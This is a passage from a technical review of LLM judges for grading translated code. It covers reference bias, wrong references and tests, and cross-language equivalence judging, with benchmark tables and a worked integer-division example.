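| C++ | 0.320 → 0.274 | 0.313 → 0.367 |
| Python | 0.279 → 0.318 | 0.294 → 0.425 |
| JavaScript | 0.316 → 0.340 | 0.315 → 0.432 |
| Average | 0.336 → 0.330 | 0.313 → 0.409 |

At the example level, the version without a reference did better on average, which Zhuo takes as a sign that some references may be biased. But the difference is only 0.006, and the reference helped in two languages and hurt in the other two. The gain at the corpus level is much clearer, since it appears in all four languages.

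A reference may therefore help a judge score consistently across tasks more than it helps the judge rank the answers to one task. Zhuo found the same pattern on CoNaLa with GPT-4 as the judge, where the reference lowered the example-level Kendall correlation from 0.612 to 0.592 but raised the corpus-level one from 0.592 to 0.632. If the pattern holds for translated code, a reference would be more useful for applying one pass mark to a batch of translations than for picking the best of several translations of one program.

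### Answers rewritten to resemble the reference

CoNaLa can't show directly whether a judge rewards resemblance to the reference, because nobody controlled how much the candidates resembled it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Curse of Knowledge*, did control it. They built a benchmark called ComplexEval to measure several biases that extra material can cause in a judge. Two of them bear on references for code:

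- Format bias means that a judge prefers answers that share superficial features with the reference, such as its structure or key words, over answers of better quality.
- Solution fixation bias means that a judge fixates on the reference's solution and penalizes valid solutions that differ from it.

The larger part of the benchmark, ComplexEval-Basic, has 1,056 pairs of answers from twelve domains, including code. In each pair, one answer is known to be better. The judge scores each answer separately, and scores that differ by 0.5 or less count as a tie. DeepSeek-V3 wrote the references, so they are probably good but may not all be correct.

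GPT-4o mini then rewrote the worse answer in each pair to look more like the reference. For general questions, its instructions were to swap two or three inessential terms for the reference's terms, imitate the reference's framing, and perhaps borrow a linking phrase, without changing any facts or reasoning. The rewritten answer should therefore still be worse, and a good judge should still prefer the other.

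The table shows the judges' accuracy in percent, without and then with a reference.

| Judge | Original answers | Rewritten answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 67.14 → 69.81 | 60.94 → 60.47 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 69.24 → 73.98 | 59.72 → 58.06 |
| GPT-4o mini | 67.52 → 70.64 | 56.72 → 56.53 |
| QwQ 32B (reasoning) | 68.62 → 72.62 | 62.10 → 60.95 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 72.32 → 72.89 | 64.31 → 59.81 |
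| o4-mini (reasoning) | 73.58 → 76.33 | 64.90 → 63.90 |

A reference raised DeepSeek-V3's accuracy by 4.74 points on the original answers but lowered it by 1.66 points on the rewritten ones. Li and colleagues conclude that the reference helps in ordinary cases and does harm when a weak answer imitates it.

For most of the judges, the reference mainly stopped helping, and its harm is easy to overstate. Most of DeepSeek-V3's decline came from the rewriting, which cut its accuracy from 69.24% to 59.72% before it saw any reference. The new wording may have been more persuasive, or GPT-4o mini may have improved some answers by borrowing from a stronger model. The further loss of 1.66 points with the reference is a net change of about 18 pairs, which could be chance for a single judge. All six judges lost accuracy, which makes chance less likely, though they all graded the same rewritten answers.

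The choice of samples also exaggerates the average effect. Li and colleagues first tried the rewriting on 40 samples from each domain. They then took the largest share of samples from the four domains where accuracy had changed most, and only four samples from each of the four domains where it had changed least. They list code among the domains with larger changes, along with reasoning, translation and rewriting.

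### Mathematics and writing

The other part, ComplexEval-Advanced, contains no code, only 400 answers from competition mathematics, creative writing and role-play. Mathematics gives the best test of a correct reference, because the references are official Olympiad solutions. The judge has to find the error in a flawed solution. DeepSeek-R1 rewrote each flawed solution in the style of the official one, with similar notation and flow, under instructions to leave every error at the same step. A rewrite succeeded if the judge located the error before the rewrite but not after it.

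Rewriting solutions in the official style raised the failure rate from 15% to 31% for DeepSeek-V3 and from 8% to 55% for GPT-4o mini. The lower rates are for unaltered solutions, and presumably arise because the judges answer differently when asked twice. Li and colleagues suspect that the judges take formulaic phrases such as "therefore" as signs of quality. They don't report how often the same rewrites fooled judges without a reference. On ComplexEval-Basic, most of the damage also occurred without a reference, so these rates probably overstate the reference's effect too.

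In the writing tests for solution fixation, the attacker added plot elements from the reference story, and a rewrite succeeded if its score rose by at least half a point. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, 44% of rewrites succeeded, compared with 7% for unaltered stories. These results are harder to interpret because a new plot can make a story better. In the published example, a curious traveler became a deeply troubled woman with a blank journal, and QwQ's score rose from 5.19 to 6.81. Li and colleagues consider the new version heavy-handed, but some readers would probably agree with the higher score.

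The tests also cover only half of the definition of solution fixation. They measure whether a judge rewards a weak answer for borrowing the reference's solution, but not whether it marks down a valid answer that uses a different one. For a grader of translated code, ComplexEval therefore provides evidence about false acceptances, such as a pass for candidate A of the averaging function, but little evidence about false rejections, such as a fail for candidate B.

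### Reasoning models

Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are more vulnerable to these biases than ordinary ones. On ComplexEval-Basic, they compared each reasoning model with an ordinary model from the same developer. When the weak answers had been rewritten, QwQ lost 1.15 points with a reference and Qwen2.5 lost 0.47, while o4-mini lost 1.00 and GPT-4o mini lost 0.19. DeepSeek-R1 lost the most, 4.50 points, compared with 1.66 for DeepSeek-V3.

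But each reasoning model was still more accurate than its counterpart on the rewritten answers, even with the reference. o4-mini scored 63.90% and GPT-4o mini 56.53%. The mathematics results don't fully support the conclusion either, because rewriting in the official style fooled QwQ 27% of the time and Qwen2.5 40%.

The results also depend on how ties are treated. With the half-point threshold, a reference raised DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on the original answers by 0.57 points. Without the threshold, the gain was 5.73 points, larger than DeepSeek-V3's. Because the scoring rule changes the results this much, the comparison can't precisely measure how much more a reasoning model depends on its reference. The three reasoning models also date from early 2025, and current ones may behave differently.

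Li and colleagues present a judge's reasoning about a role-play scene as an example of overreliance. The judge compared the scene with the original dialogue and marked a character down for talking more than she does there, although the prompt included a warning that references may contain errors. However, the scoring rules for role-play list reactions that contrast with the reference as a flaw, so the judge was at least partly following the rules.

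### Telling the judge how to use a reference

Better instructions might help if the instructions are part of the problem. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* compared two ways of telling a judge what a reference is for. The judges chose the better of two answers to general prompts, and their choices were compared with human preferences. GPT-4o wrote the references. This is not a study of code, and the judges in the main comparison were 11 open models from 2024 or earlier.

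The RefMatch prompt tells the judge to pick the answer closer to the reference. The RefEval prompt tells it to pick the answer that follows the instruction better, using the reference to check facts and see what a successful answer looks like.

| Prompt | Accuracy, 11 open models | Accuracy, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| No reference | 73.7% | 86.8% |
| Reference with little guidance (two earlier prompts) | 74.0%, 74.8% | 86.3%, 84.8% |
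| RefMatch | 77.7% | 84.6% |
| RefEval | 79.1% | 87.6% |

For the open models, adding a reference with little guidance barely helped, and either of the explicit prompts did better. Compared with having no reference, GPT-4o did worse when told to match the reference and slightly better with RefEval. A capable judge may lose more by matching because it could have judged well without the reference. GPT-4o had also written the references it used, so they gave it little new information.

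RefEval doesn't always do better. In one of the five datasets, the worse answer in each pair has been made superficially attractive, and Qwen2.5 72B did slightly better on it with RefMatch (81.0%) than with RefEval (79.9%). The quality of the reference matters on that dataset too. When a person corrected some of GPT-4o's flawed references, GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge rose by 1.7 points with RefMatch and 1.6 with RefEval.

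These results only partly answer ComplexEval. An attractive answer in that dataset might have a more engaging tone or better formatting, but nobody wrote it to imitate the reference. It is still unclear whether RefEval would protect a judge from answers that imitate the reference.

Judge designers still use both kinds of instruction. The prompt in *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), a study of question answering, tells the judge to accept an answer only if it is "semantically equivalent" to the reference. *L2-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for language teaching, instructs its judge to treat the reference as a guide and includes a reminder that valid alternatives exist. The stricter rule suits questions with one right answer. It could also suit code translation if "equivalent" means functionally equivalent, because a correct reference behaves exactly like the source program. However, the judge might interpret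 "equivalent" as requiring similar code.

### The averaging function under both instructions

The averaging function is an untested illustration of how the choice of instruction could matter. The reference is `int((a + b) / 2)`. Candidate A, `(a + b) // 2`, is wrong for negative odd sums, while candidate B is correct but needs a second line and a condition.

A judge that picks the closer match will tend to choose A, which adds the numbers and halves the sum in a single expression, as the reference does. As a safeguard, RefMatch includes an instruction to identify the essential aspects of the reference and ignore surface similarities that don't meet the requirements. A judge following it would choose B if it recognized the rounding as essential, but would still choose A if it regarded `int()` as a detail.

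Under RefEval, the judge should start from the task, which in translation means the C program. That program returns -1 for -3 and 0. The reference shows how to get -1 in Python, and A returns -2, so B is better. But RefEval and RefMatch both discourage content that goes beyond the reference. B's condition does go beyond it, and B would be wrong without that condition. Anyone adapting these prompts to code should probably remove that rule.

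Now suppose someone disguises A in the way ComplexEval disguises weak answers:

```python
def avg(a, b):
    return int((a + b) // 2)
```

The call to `int()` has no effect because `//` has already rounded the result down to a whole number, so the function still returns -2 for -3 and 0. But it now differs from the reference by a single slash, and its BLEU score, again calculated on the function body, rises from 0.39 to 0.74. Adding `int()` also removes the clearest hint that A rounds differently. A judge that matches code against the reference now has even more reason to accept A, while a judge that works out what the function returns for -3 and 0 would still reject it.

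## Wrong references and wrong test results

Most of the references in CoNaLa and ComplexEval were right, but they sometimes misled judges. A wrong reference is more dangerous, because a grader can compare every translation with it perfectly and still reach wrong verdicts. The tests used to score judges can also be wrong, which makes judges look better or worse than they are. Most of the evidence on errors in references and tests comes from translated code, but the experiments on how LLM judges react to a bad reference all concern answers to questions, and many of the judges date from 2024.

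### One wrong slash in the reference

Suppose the Python reference for the averaging function mistakenly uses `(a + b) // 2`, the same line as candidate A. A grader that compares outputs perfectly will then accept A, which is wrong, and reject candidate B, which is correct. Better tests don't help, because B passes if the tests use only positive numbers and fails once they include a negative odd sum.

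Suppose that 100 programs each have one reference and one candidate translation, that 10 of the references are wrong, and that 60% of the candidates are correct, whether or not their reference is. On average, 10 × 0.6 = 6 correct candidates are then compared with a wrong reference. All six fail if the tests include an input on which their reference is wrong. The other four candidates compared with a wrong reference are wrong themselves, and they pass only if they repeat its error.

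Six false rejections are about one in seven of all rejections, but this share grows as translators improve. If 95% of the candidates are correct, the same ten references cause 9.5 false rejections on average, and about two thirds of all rejections are false.

The assumption that human and model errors are independent is doubtful, because programs that a human translator gets wrong are probably harder for a model too. If only 30% of the candidates compared with a wrong reference are correct, there are three false rejections instead of six. However, the other seven candidates are wrong, and some of them may pass because the model made the same mistake as the human.

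### Errors in published references

Ten wrong references in a hundred may be close to the real rate. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024) cleaned TransCoder's test set by hand for *Exploring and Unleashing the Power of Large Language Models*, the paper that introduced UniTrans. They checked 568 functions that had tests, each written in Python, Java and C++, and found 252 errors: 132 in Python, 58 in Java and 62 in C++. If each error affected a different program, about 15% of the programs would be faulty, and 23% of the Python ones. But the count includes errors in the test scripts, so the share of wrong references must be lower.

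Even in the cleaned set, whether a reference is right can depend on the inputs. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, the C++ line is `return (b/m-1)*(b/m)/2`, and the Python reference replaces each `/` with `//`. For b = -3 and m = 2, the C++ line returns 1 and the Python line returns 3. The original problem may well allow only positive numbers, in which case the difference does no harm, but this is the same trap as in the averaging function.

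Human translators sometimes change a program's behaviour on purpose. *MatchFixAgent* (Ibrahimzada, Paulsen and colleagues, 2025) examined disputed verdicts on RustRepoTrans, a benchmark of human-written translations into Rust. In 11 of the disputes, the benchmark's reference translation was not functionally equivalent to the source program. Developers restructured some of the benchmark's translations to suit Rust, so these references may be good Rust code but the wrong standard for a faithful translation.

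Yan and colleagues cite research showing that about half the solutions in CodeNet, a large collection of contest programs, are incorrect, and they consider it unsuitable for code translation. No one seems to have published a count of wrong references in their own translation dataset, CodeTransOcean, or in another, XLCoST. CodeTransOcean has no tests for judging whether a translation works (*NL in the Middle*, 2025), so errors in it could easily go unnoticed.

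Jiao and colleagues checked XLCoST for duplicated and trivial pairs, but not for errors. They found that CodeT5 reproduced 511 of 1,000 test references exactly. If any of those 511 are wrong, CodeT5's translations contain the same errors and would still receive a perfect overlap score.

A reference can also go out of date. *SciCode-Verified* (2026), an audit of a benchmark for generating scientific code, lists five subproblems whose expected values changed only because the same reference code gives different results in a modern software environment.

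Sometimes the source program contains the error. *RulER* (2025), a study of repairing translations, excluded cases in which the outputs differed because of errors in the source program, such as integer overflow. The averaging function has this problem if both arguments are 2,000,000,000. Their sum is too large for a 32-bit integer, so the C program will typically return -147,483,648. A Python translation returns the correct average, 2,000,000,000, but a grader that compares outputs will count it as a mismatch.

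### When the judge disbelieves the reference

A program that compares outputs follows the reference even when it is wrong. An LLM judge may detect the error, but it may also reject a correct reference. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested how judges respond to wrong references by substituting them for correct ones.

They used four question-answering datasets and thirteen judges. In a random swap, they replaced the reference with another answer of the same type from the same dataset. For a question about a goalkeeper, for example, they swapped Gianluigi Buffon for Joyce John II, who isn't a footballer. In a plausible swap, GPT-5 supplied a believable wrong answer, such as the goalkeeper Jens Lehmann. Each question had two candidate answers, one agreeing with the original reference and one with the new reference. The judge was supposed to accept whichever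 candidate agreed with the reference in its prompt, even if that reference was false.

The table shows some of the judges' accuracies in percent, with the original reference and then with the swapped one. SciQ contains science questions, and PopQA contains mostly questions about who somebody is.

| Judge | SciQ, random swap | SciQ, plausible swap | PopQA, random swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0 → 36.2 | 92.0 → 78.8 | 99.2 → 85.7 |
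| GPT-4o | 98.5 → 49.8 | 99.1 → 77.1 | 98.0 → 70.9 |
| Qwen3 30B | 98.6 → 49.3 | 91.7 → 72.6 | 99.5 → 86.5 |
| Qwen3 30B (reasoning) | 99.0 → 85.2 | 99.2 → 95.7 | 99.7 → 97.8 |
| GPT-5 | 97.6 → 95.3 | 99.4 → 98.1 | 99.7 → 99.3 |

Across all the datasets and both kinds of swap, GPT-4o lost between 8 and 49 points, while GPT-5 never lost more than 2.8.

A judge that ignored the swapped reference and relied only on correct knowledge would score 0%, because it would accept the true answer and reject the one that matched the reference. A judge that rejected everything would score 50%. So would a judge that accepted an answer only if it agreed with both the reference and the judge's own correct knowledge, because it would reject both answers. GPT-4o's 49.8% on SciQ is about what we would expect from this last kind of judge, which fits Lee and colleagues' finding that judges did worst on candidates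 that matched the swapped reference.

To test whether the judges' own knowledge was the cause, the researchers took questions that a judge had answered wrongly and used its wrong answer as the reference. The loss of accuracy almost disappeared, so the judges could evidently follow a false reference when it matched their own answer. The losses were larger when the swapped-in name was famous and smaller for facts that change quickly, presumably because models are less confident about those facts.

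Prompting GPT-4o with a more direct instruction reduced its accuracy loss on SciQ with random swaps from 48.7 to 34.1 points, but asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 66.2. A loss that large leaves an accuracy of at most 34%, so GPT-4o must also have accepted many answers that contradicted the reference.

Lee and colleagues conclude that larger models aren't reliably better at following the reference. But the reasoning models they tested did much better than the others, so newer judges may follow the reference far more reliably than GPT-4o did.

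Following the reference helps only if the reference is right. The experiment counts following a false reference as success, but a grader of translated code is supposed to determine whether T matches S. If the reference is the incorrect `(a + b) // 2`, a judge that follows it accepts A and rejects B, while a judge that relies on its own knowledge of C and Python could get both right. But if the reference is the correct `int((a + b) / 2)`, a judge that wrongly treats C division as rounding down might dismiss the reference as a mistake and accept A.

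Two differences make it hard to predict how judges of translated code would behave. First, they can usually see the source program, so they can settle a conflict by working through the code instead of relying on memory. Second, a wrong slash in a reference solution is much harder to notice than a reference answer that names a goalkeeper who never played football, and a judge that doesn't notice the conflict will probably follow the reference. Plausible swaps, which are closer to real errors in references, generally caused smaller losses than random ones. No one seems to have run this experiment on translated code.

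### References that judges write themselves

A team without a trusted solution could ask the judge to write one. *Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tests this with eleven judges on tasks such as multiple-choice questions, mathematics and dialogue, but not code. Each judge answered the question, then used its own answer as the reference. On MMLU Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, this worked better than ordinary step-by-step judging for judges that could answer more than about half the questions correctly. The researchers expect the threshold to differ on other datasets and warn that a judge whose own answer is wrong may penalize a correct one.

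Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, show where self-written references fall short. They separated the questions that a judge could answer from those it couldn't. The questions covered mathematics, reasoning and finance. These are GPT-4o's agreement scores with human graders, where 1 is perfect:

| Questions | No reference | Its own answer | Human-written reference |
|---|---|---|---|
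| GPT-4o answered correctly | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o answered wrongly | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.67 |

On the questions that GPT-4o got wrong, using its own answer as the reference barely changed the agreement, while a human-written reference more than tripled it. The human graders had the same human-written reference, which probably inflates the figures in the last column but is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

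Unchecked references from a model can also end up in a benchmark. Krumdick and colleagues examined 40 references that GPT-4 had written for MT-Bench, a popular test of chatbots, and found that 15 were wrong or inconsistent. One concerned the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (-1, 1) and (3, 3). The area is 3, but GPT-4 lost a minus sign and concluded that the area was 0 and there was no triangle.

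The equivalent for translated code would be a judge that writes its own translation. If it makes the same mistake as candidate A and writes `(a + b) // 2`, it will treat candidate A as a perfect match. A shared mistake is especially likely if the same model, or a similar one, wrote the candidate. The team could catch the mistake by testing the judge's translation against the source program, but if the source program runs, they can test the candidate that way directly. A self-written reference is therefore most useful when the source program doesn't run, which is also when the reference is hardest to check.

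### References with gaps

A reference can also be incomplete. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) studied 26 answers to factual questions that reference-based labels marked wrong but human annotators found to be correct. LLM judges that saw only the references gave these answers average scores of 0.29 to 0.34 out of 1. Judges that also received facts retrieved from Wikipedia gave them 0.65 to 0.78.

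Feng and colleagues estimate from a larger sample that about 30% of the answers that reference-based labels marked wrong were correct, but only about 4% of those marked correct were wrong. Their grader, FactForm, therefore treats a match with the reference as reliable and looks for other evidence when there is no match. It deducted an average of 0.08 points from correct answers, while judges given only the references deducted 0.16 to 0.20.

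For translated code, the source program could supply that other evidence whenever T and R disagree. Gaps in the reference should be less of a problem than in question answering, because a correct reference program produces an output for every valid input, while a list of accepted answers can omit correct ones. But trusting a match is riskier, because programmers and models can easily make the same mistake about rounding.

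### Correct translations that fail their tests

Most studies of LLM judges for code treat test results as the truth. Rabbi, Saha and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Translation Accuracy*, looked for correct translations that had failed testing. They translated programs between C, C++, Java, Python and Go, using GPT-4o and two other models from 2024 or earlier. About 600 of GPT-4o's 6,164 translations failed, and the researchers inspected 150 of these failures by hand. They attributed a failure to the test set-up if the translation passed after they corrected the set-up without changing the translated code.

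They found several ways for correct code to fail:

- The command that compiled a C program left out a library it needed, such as the one for mathematical functions.
- The time limit came from a fast language such as C++, so a correct Python translation ran out of time.
- A model had converted the tests from Python to Java and got some of them wrong. This affected about 5 to 10% of the 164 EvalPlus programs, or 8 to 16 of them.
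- The original tests were wrong, as in four cases from AVATAR, a benchmark of Java and Python programs.

Rabbi and colleagues call the number of false failures significant but don't report what share of the 150 were false failures. The three annotators also inspected separate sets of cases, so only one person judged each case.

Suppose, for illustration, that 120 of the 600 failures were correct translations. A perfect judge would disagree with the tests on those 120, and its measured accuracy on all 6,164 translations would still be 98%. But it would appear to have accepted 120 of 600 wrong programs, a false acceptance rate of 20%. On a balanced sample of 600 passes and the 600 failures, its measured accuracy would be only 90% and its correlation with the test results would be 0.82, and it could improve these scores only by rejecting correct translations.

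Some avoidable failures come from the translations rather than the tests. Sometimes the model wrote the right function but no code to call it, so the program printed nothing. A judge that compares the functions might reasonably accept such a translation, even though the whole program isn't equivalent to the original.

*AVATAR* (Ahmad, Tushar and colleagues, 2021) had further problems with its expected outputs. The dataset contains 9,515 programming problems with solutions, but only 250 came with tests. Saha, Rabbi and colleagues (2024), in *Specification-Driven Code Translation Powered by Large Language Models*, ran the source programs and found that some of them didn't produce the outputs that their own tests expected. Some expected outputs were cut off with an ellipsis. A faithful translation would fail such a test because it prints what the source program prints. Saha and colleagues completed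 the truncated outputs and dropped 11 Python and 10 Java programs that they couldn't repair.

Ibrahimzada and colleagues give a real example of how such errors affect a grader's score. Their reference-free grader, MatchFixAgent, is an LLM agent that compares the source function with its translation, then writes and runs its own tests. The main experiments used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025. MatchFixAgent agreed with the verdicts of existing test-based checkers on 72.8% of 1,571 translated functions, which would be its accuracy if those verdicts were all correct.

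Two of the researchers then examined 145 disagreements and found that the agent was right in 88, or 60.7%. The agent's true accuracy was close to 90% if those cases are typical for each benchmark and the verdicts on which both sides agreed were right. This estimate may be somewhat high because the researchers were judging their own tool. On RustRepoTrans, the agent was right in only 12.5% of the disagreements.

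Of the checkers' 88 wrong verdicts, 27 came from errors in converting test values between languages. For example, one checker turned Go's characters into different characters in Rust. Another 11 wrong verdicts came from defining equivalence too strictly.

### Wrong translations that pass

The largest group of wrong verdicts, 42 of the 88, came from inadequate tests. In one case, a Go function counted the characters in a string, while the Rust translation counted bytes. The two counts are the same for plain English text, which was all the project's tests used. The agent exposed the error by writing a test with an emoji, since a smiley is one character but four bytes.

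Some benchmarks have very few tests. Saha and colleagues list a widely used CodeNet subset with only one test per program, and another with three. They also found that an earlier study had released unfinished Java tests, with comments such as "Token size exceeded" where more tests should have been.

The averaging function shows how much the number of tests matters. Candidate A would have a 75% chance of passing one random test, a 42% chance of passing all three if there were three, and a 0.3% chance of passing all twenty if there were twenty, which is about AVATAR's average.

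Suppose a benchmark with one random test per program contains 100 translations with this kind of error. About 75 of them pass, so the benchmark records 75 false rejections for a judge that correctly rejects all 100, and 75 correct verdicts for a judge that accepts everything. Sparse tests therefore favour lenient judges. Readers often can't tell how serious the problem is, because only 13.6% of the test-based benchmarks surveyed in *Code Benchmarks Should Prioritize Rigor, Reliability, and Reproducibility* (2025) report how much of the code their tests cover.

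A judge and the tests can also be wrong together. Ibrahimzada and colleagues checked 110 translations on which their agent and the existing checkers agreed, and found that both were wrong in four. In one of the four, a Rust translation returned an error when a word was missing from a table, whereas the Go original treated the word's value as zero and continued. Neither the project's tests nor the agent's included a missing word.

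## Judging equivalence across programming languages in PolyHuman

A judge without a reference has to compare the source program S with the candidate translation T, which is in a different language. A reference R would let it compare T with another program in the target language instead. If LLMs are much worse at comparing programs across languages, that alone might justify the effort of writing references. In the most direct test of this, published by Sun and colleagues in August 2026, the best of nine models did about equally well within one language and across two.

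The PolyHuman dataset contains people's solutions to programming contests, not machine translations. It is still more relevant to translation than to code generation, because the judge compares two programs.

### Correct and wrong contest solutions

The solutions come from CodeContests, a large public collection. For each problem, Sun and colleagues randomly drew two correct solutions and one wrong one in each of C++, Java and Python. A solution counts as correct if it passed all the contest's tests. Two correct solutions make an equivalent pair, and a correct one and a wrong one make a non-equivalent pair. This gives 15 kinds of pair, six with both solutions in the same language and nine with solutions in different languages. The researchers tested 500 pairs of each kind, all from the same 500 problems.

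The models had to answer yes or no. Eight were open models with 3 to 20 billion parameters, all but one from 2024 or earlier. The ninth was OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model from 2025 that the paper calls GPT-o4-mini. The prompt seems to have included the contest problem's description and the two programs.

### One language or two

On equivalent pairs, o4-mini was right 80 to 84% of the time within a language and 81 to 85% across languages. On non-equivalent pairs, it was right 83 to 93% of the time within a language and 87 to 93% across.

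Each wrong program appears in several kinds of pair, which allows a closer comparison. The judge compares it with a correct program in the same language, which serves as a reference, and with correct programs in the other two languages, which serve as the source program. The table shows how often o4-mini correctly judged that the two programs were not equivalent.

| Language of the wrong program | Correct program in the same language | Correct program in another language |
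|---|---|---|
| C++ | 83% | 89% (Java), 87% (Python) |
| Java | 89% | 93% (C++), 90% (Python) |
| Python | 93% | 92% (Java), 92% (C++) |

With 500 pairs, each figure has a margin of error of 2 to 3 points. The clearest difference is in the first row, where o4-mini caught more wrong C++ programs when it compared them with Java programs than with other C++ programs. Perhaps a wrong C++ program looks too much like a correct C++ program, but nobody has tested that explanation.

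o4-mini therefore did little or no worse at judging equivalence across languages than within one. On this evidence, letting the judge compare programs in a single language is not a good reason to write a reference. But this result may not apply to translation, for several reasons.

Different people wrote the programs in each pair, whereas a translation follows its source, so correct translations are probably easier to recognise. In the same study, o4-mini scored 97% on SeqCoBench, which pairs short Python programs with slightly edited copies, but only 82% on EquiBench's pairs of independently written Python programs. Wrong translations, however, could be harder to catch, because a close translation may be wrong in only one operator.

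The problem description may also have helped. A judge given the description can check each program against it while barely comparing the programs to each other. In a translation project, the source program is often the only description available.

*LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations* also used CodeContests, but left out the descriptions and made small edits to the programs, such as swapping the two branches of a condition. Some edits preserved the program's behaviour and others broke it. The edits lowered the models' accuracy significantly, and the researchers report that the problem was worse when the two programs were in different languages. Most of the main results come from GPT-4o and small open models of 2024 or earlier, although the researchers also tested GPT-5.1. The disagreement with PolyHuman could come from the missing descriptions, the weaker models or the subtler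 errors. Until someone tests these separately, the finding that a second language has little effect on accuracy applies only to reasoning models given the descriptions.

### Models that accept nearly everything

The other eight models did worse than o4-mini, some much worse. The table shows the average accuracy in percent for each kind of pair, calculated from Sun and colleagues' results for individual languages.

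| Judge model | Equivalent, one language | Equivalent, two languages | Non-equivalent, one language | Non-equivalent, two languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 82 | 83 | 88 | 91 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 62 | 63 | 93 | 90 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 55 | 57 | 67 | 60 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 69 | 70 | 49 | 40 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 59 | 61 | 49 | 46 |
| CodeLlama 13B | 38 | 33 | 67 | 70 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98 | 99 | 5 | 2 |
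| CodeLlama 7B | 98 | 98 | 3 | 3 |
| Mistral 7B | 100 | 100 | 2 | 1 |

The last three models labelled almost every pair equivalent, so they would miss nearly every error if used to judge translations. (According to one passage in the paper, the Llama models tend to answer "not equivalent", but the paper's figures for Llama 3.1 8B show the opposite.) GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from 2025, caught about nine in ten wrong programs but rejected more than a third of the correct ones.

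Only the two Qwen models clearly lost accuracy across languages. They accepted about as many equivalent pairs as they did within one language, but the share of non-equivalent pairs they caught fell by 8 to 10 points. A reference in the target language might therefore help a weak judge more than a strong one. But neither Qwen model was much better than guessing even within one language.

These leanings can change from one benchmark to another. Llama 3.1 8B scored 84% on SeqCoBench, so it can reject a program. PolyHuman's programs are much longer, and a weak model given one problem description and two plausible attempts at it may simply answer yes. Requiring only a yes or no also leaves models that don't reason by default little room to work through the code. A team can test its own judge by deliberately breaking a few translations and checking whether the judge rejects them.

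### Harder problems

CodeContests grades its problems from A (easy) to G (expert). As the problems got harder, the share of equivalent pairs that o4-mini correctly accepted fell from 83.0% to 54.2%, and the share of non-equivalent pairs it wrongly accepted rose from 5.5% to 33.3%. If half the pairs were equivalent, its accuracy would fall from 89% on the easiest problems to 60% on the hardest, compared with 50% for guessing.

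These figures come from pairs in a single language, so the judge did badly even when it had a correct program in the same language. A reference might therefore not help much when the algorithm is hard to follow, at least if the reference solves the problem differently.

Longer programs were also falsely accepted more often, but this effect disappeared once Sun and colleagues controlled for difficulty and other factors. That is mildly good news for ordinary business code, which is often long but rarely uses expert-level algorithms. But PolyHuman's programs average only 35 to 110 lines, depending on the language, so the result may not hold for much longer programs.

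### Similarity to the other program

Sun and colleagues also asked whether o4-mini was more likely to call two programs equivalent if they looked alike. They measured the resemblance with CodeBLEU, the overlap score that combines text, syntax and data flow. They then fitted a statistical model to about 3,000 verdicts, controlling for the correct answer, problem difficulty, language and program length.

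Each step up in CodeBLEU multiplied the odds of a "yes" by 1.236. If a step is one standard deviation, as the model's other figures suggest, it would raise a non-equivalent pair's chance of acceptance from 10% to 12%, for example. Actual equivalence had a much larger effect, with the odds of a "yes" about 43 times higher for an equivalent pair than for a non-equivalent one. So o4-mini's answers depended mostly on whether the programs behaved the same, with a small bias towards programs that look alike.

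Even that small effect may not be entirely bias. When a wrong program closely resembles a correct one, its bug is often small, and small bugs are hard for any reader to find. The statistical model accounts for problem difficulty but not for bug size. ComplexEval avoided this confound by rewriting wrong answers to look more like the reference while keeping their errors, but nobody seems to have done the same for pairs of programs in different languages.

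The 3,000 verdicts all concern pairs in one language, so strictly speaking they apply only to a judge that compares T with R. A judge that compares T with S could easily show the same preference for resemblance, because a literal translation keeps the source program's names, order and structure even when it is wrong, as candidate A of the averaging function does. A judge with this preference would tend to accept A and reject the correct but less similar candidate B, with or without a reference.

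### Unstable verdicts and systematic errors

To study the errors more closely, Sun and colleagues gave o4-mini the same prompt three times for each of 900 pairs. The verdict changed between runs for 162 pairs, or 18%. Users can't turn off the randomness in o4-mini's answers.

o4-mini misjudged 81 pairs in at least two of three attempts. If those are the only pairs a majority vote would get wrong, the vote would be right on 91% of pairs, compared with 87% for the single verdicts in the main experiment. The samples differ, but asking three times probably helps. Of the 81 errors, 46 were false acceptances and 35 were false rejections. The error rate was again no higher across languages (46 of 540 pairs) than within one (35 of 360).

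The researchers then gave the 81 cases to two newer models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash, and asked them to reason step by step. Both newer models got 19 cases right that o4-mini had got wrong, but all three models failed on 24, or about 30%. A second model can therefore catch some of the first one's errors. The results don't measure the newer models' general accuracy, because the researchers chose the cases for o4-mini's failures and didn't look for pairs that only the other models get wrong.

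Nine of the 81 errors disappeared when o4-mini itself had to reason step by step. The researchers sorted the remaining 72 by cause:

| Cause | Cases |
|---|---|
| Missed a detail of how the program runs | 21 |
| Misunderstood the language or a built-in function | 11 |
| Decided too early, because the programs take a similar approach | 11 |
| Misinterpreted a key property of the algorithm | 6 |
| Lacked mathematical or other specialist knowledge | 5 |
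| Misunderstood what equivalence means | 1 |
| The label was at fault, and the model was right | 17 |

The second row should worry a translator most. In one of these cases, a Java program searches a sorted list that contains duplicates. The library's search function may return the position of any of them, but the model's reasoning relied on it returning a particular one. Overlooking the difference between division in C and Python would be the same type of error. A reference in the target language could help with such errors.

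In the largest group, the model understood the general idea but didn't follow the variables closely enough. For instance, two programs both collected the prime factors of some numbers, but only one divided out each factor after finding it, which exposed further factors. Running both programs would help the judge catch such differences, but having a reference doesn't obviously help.

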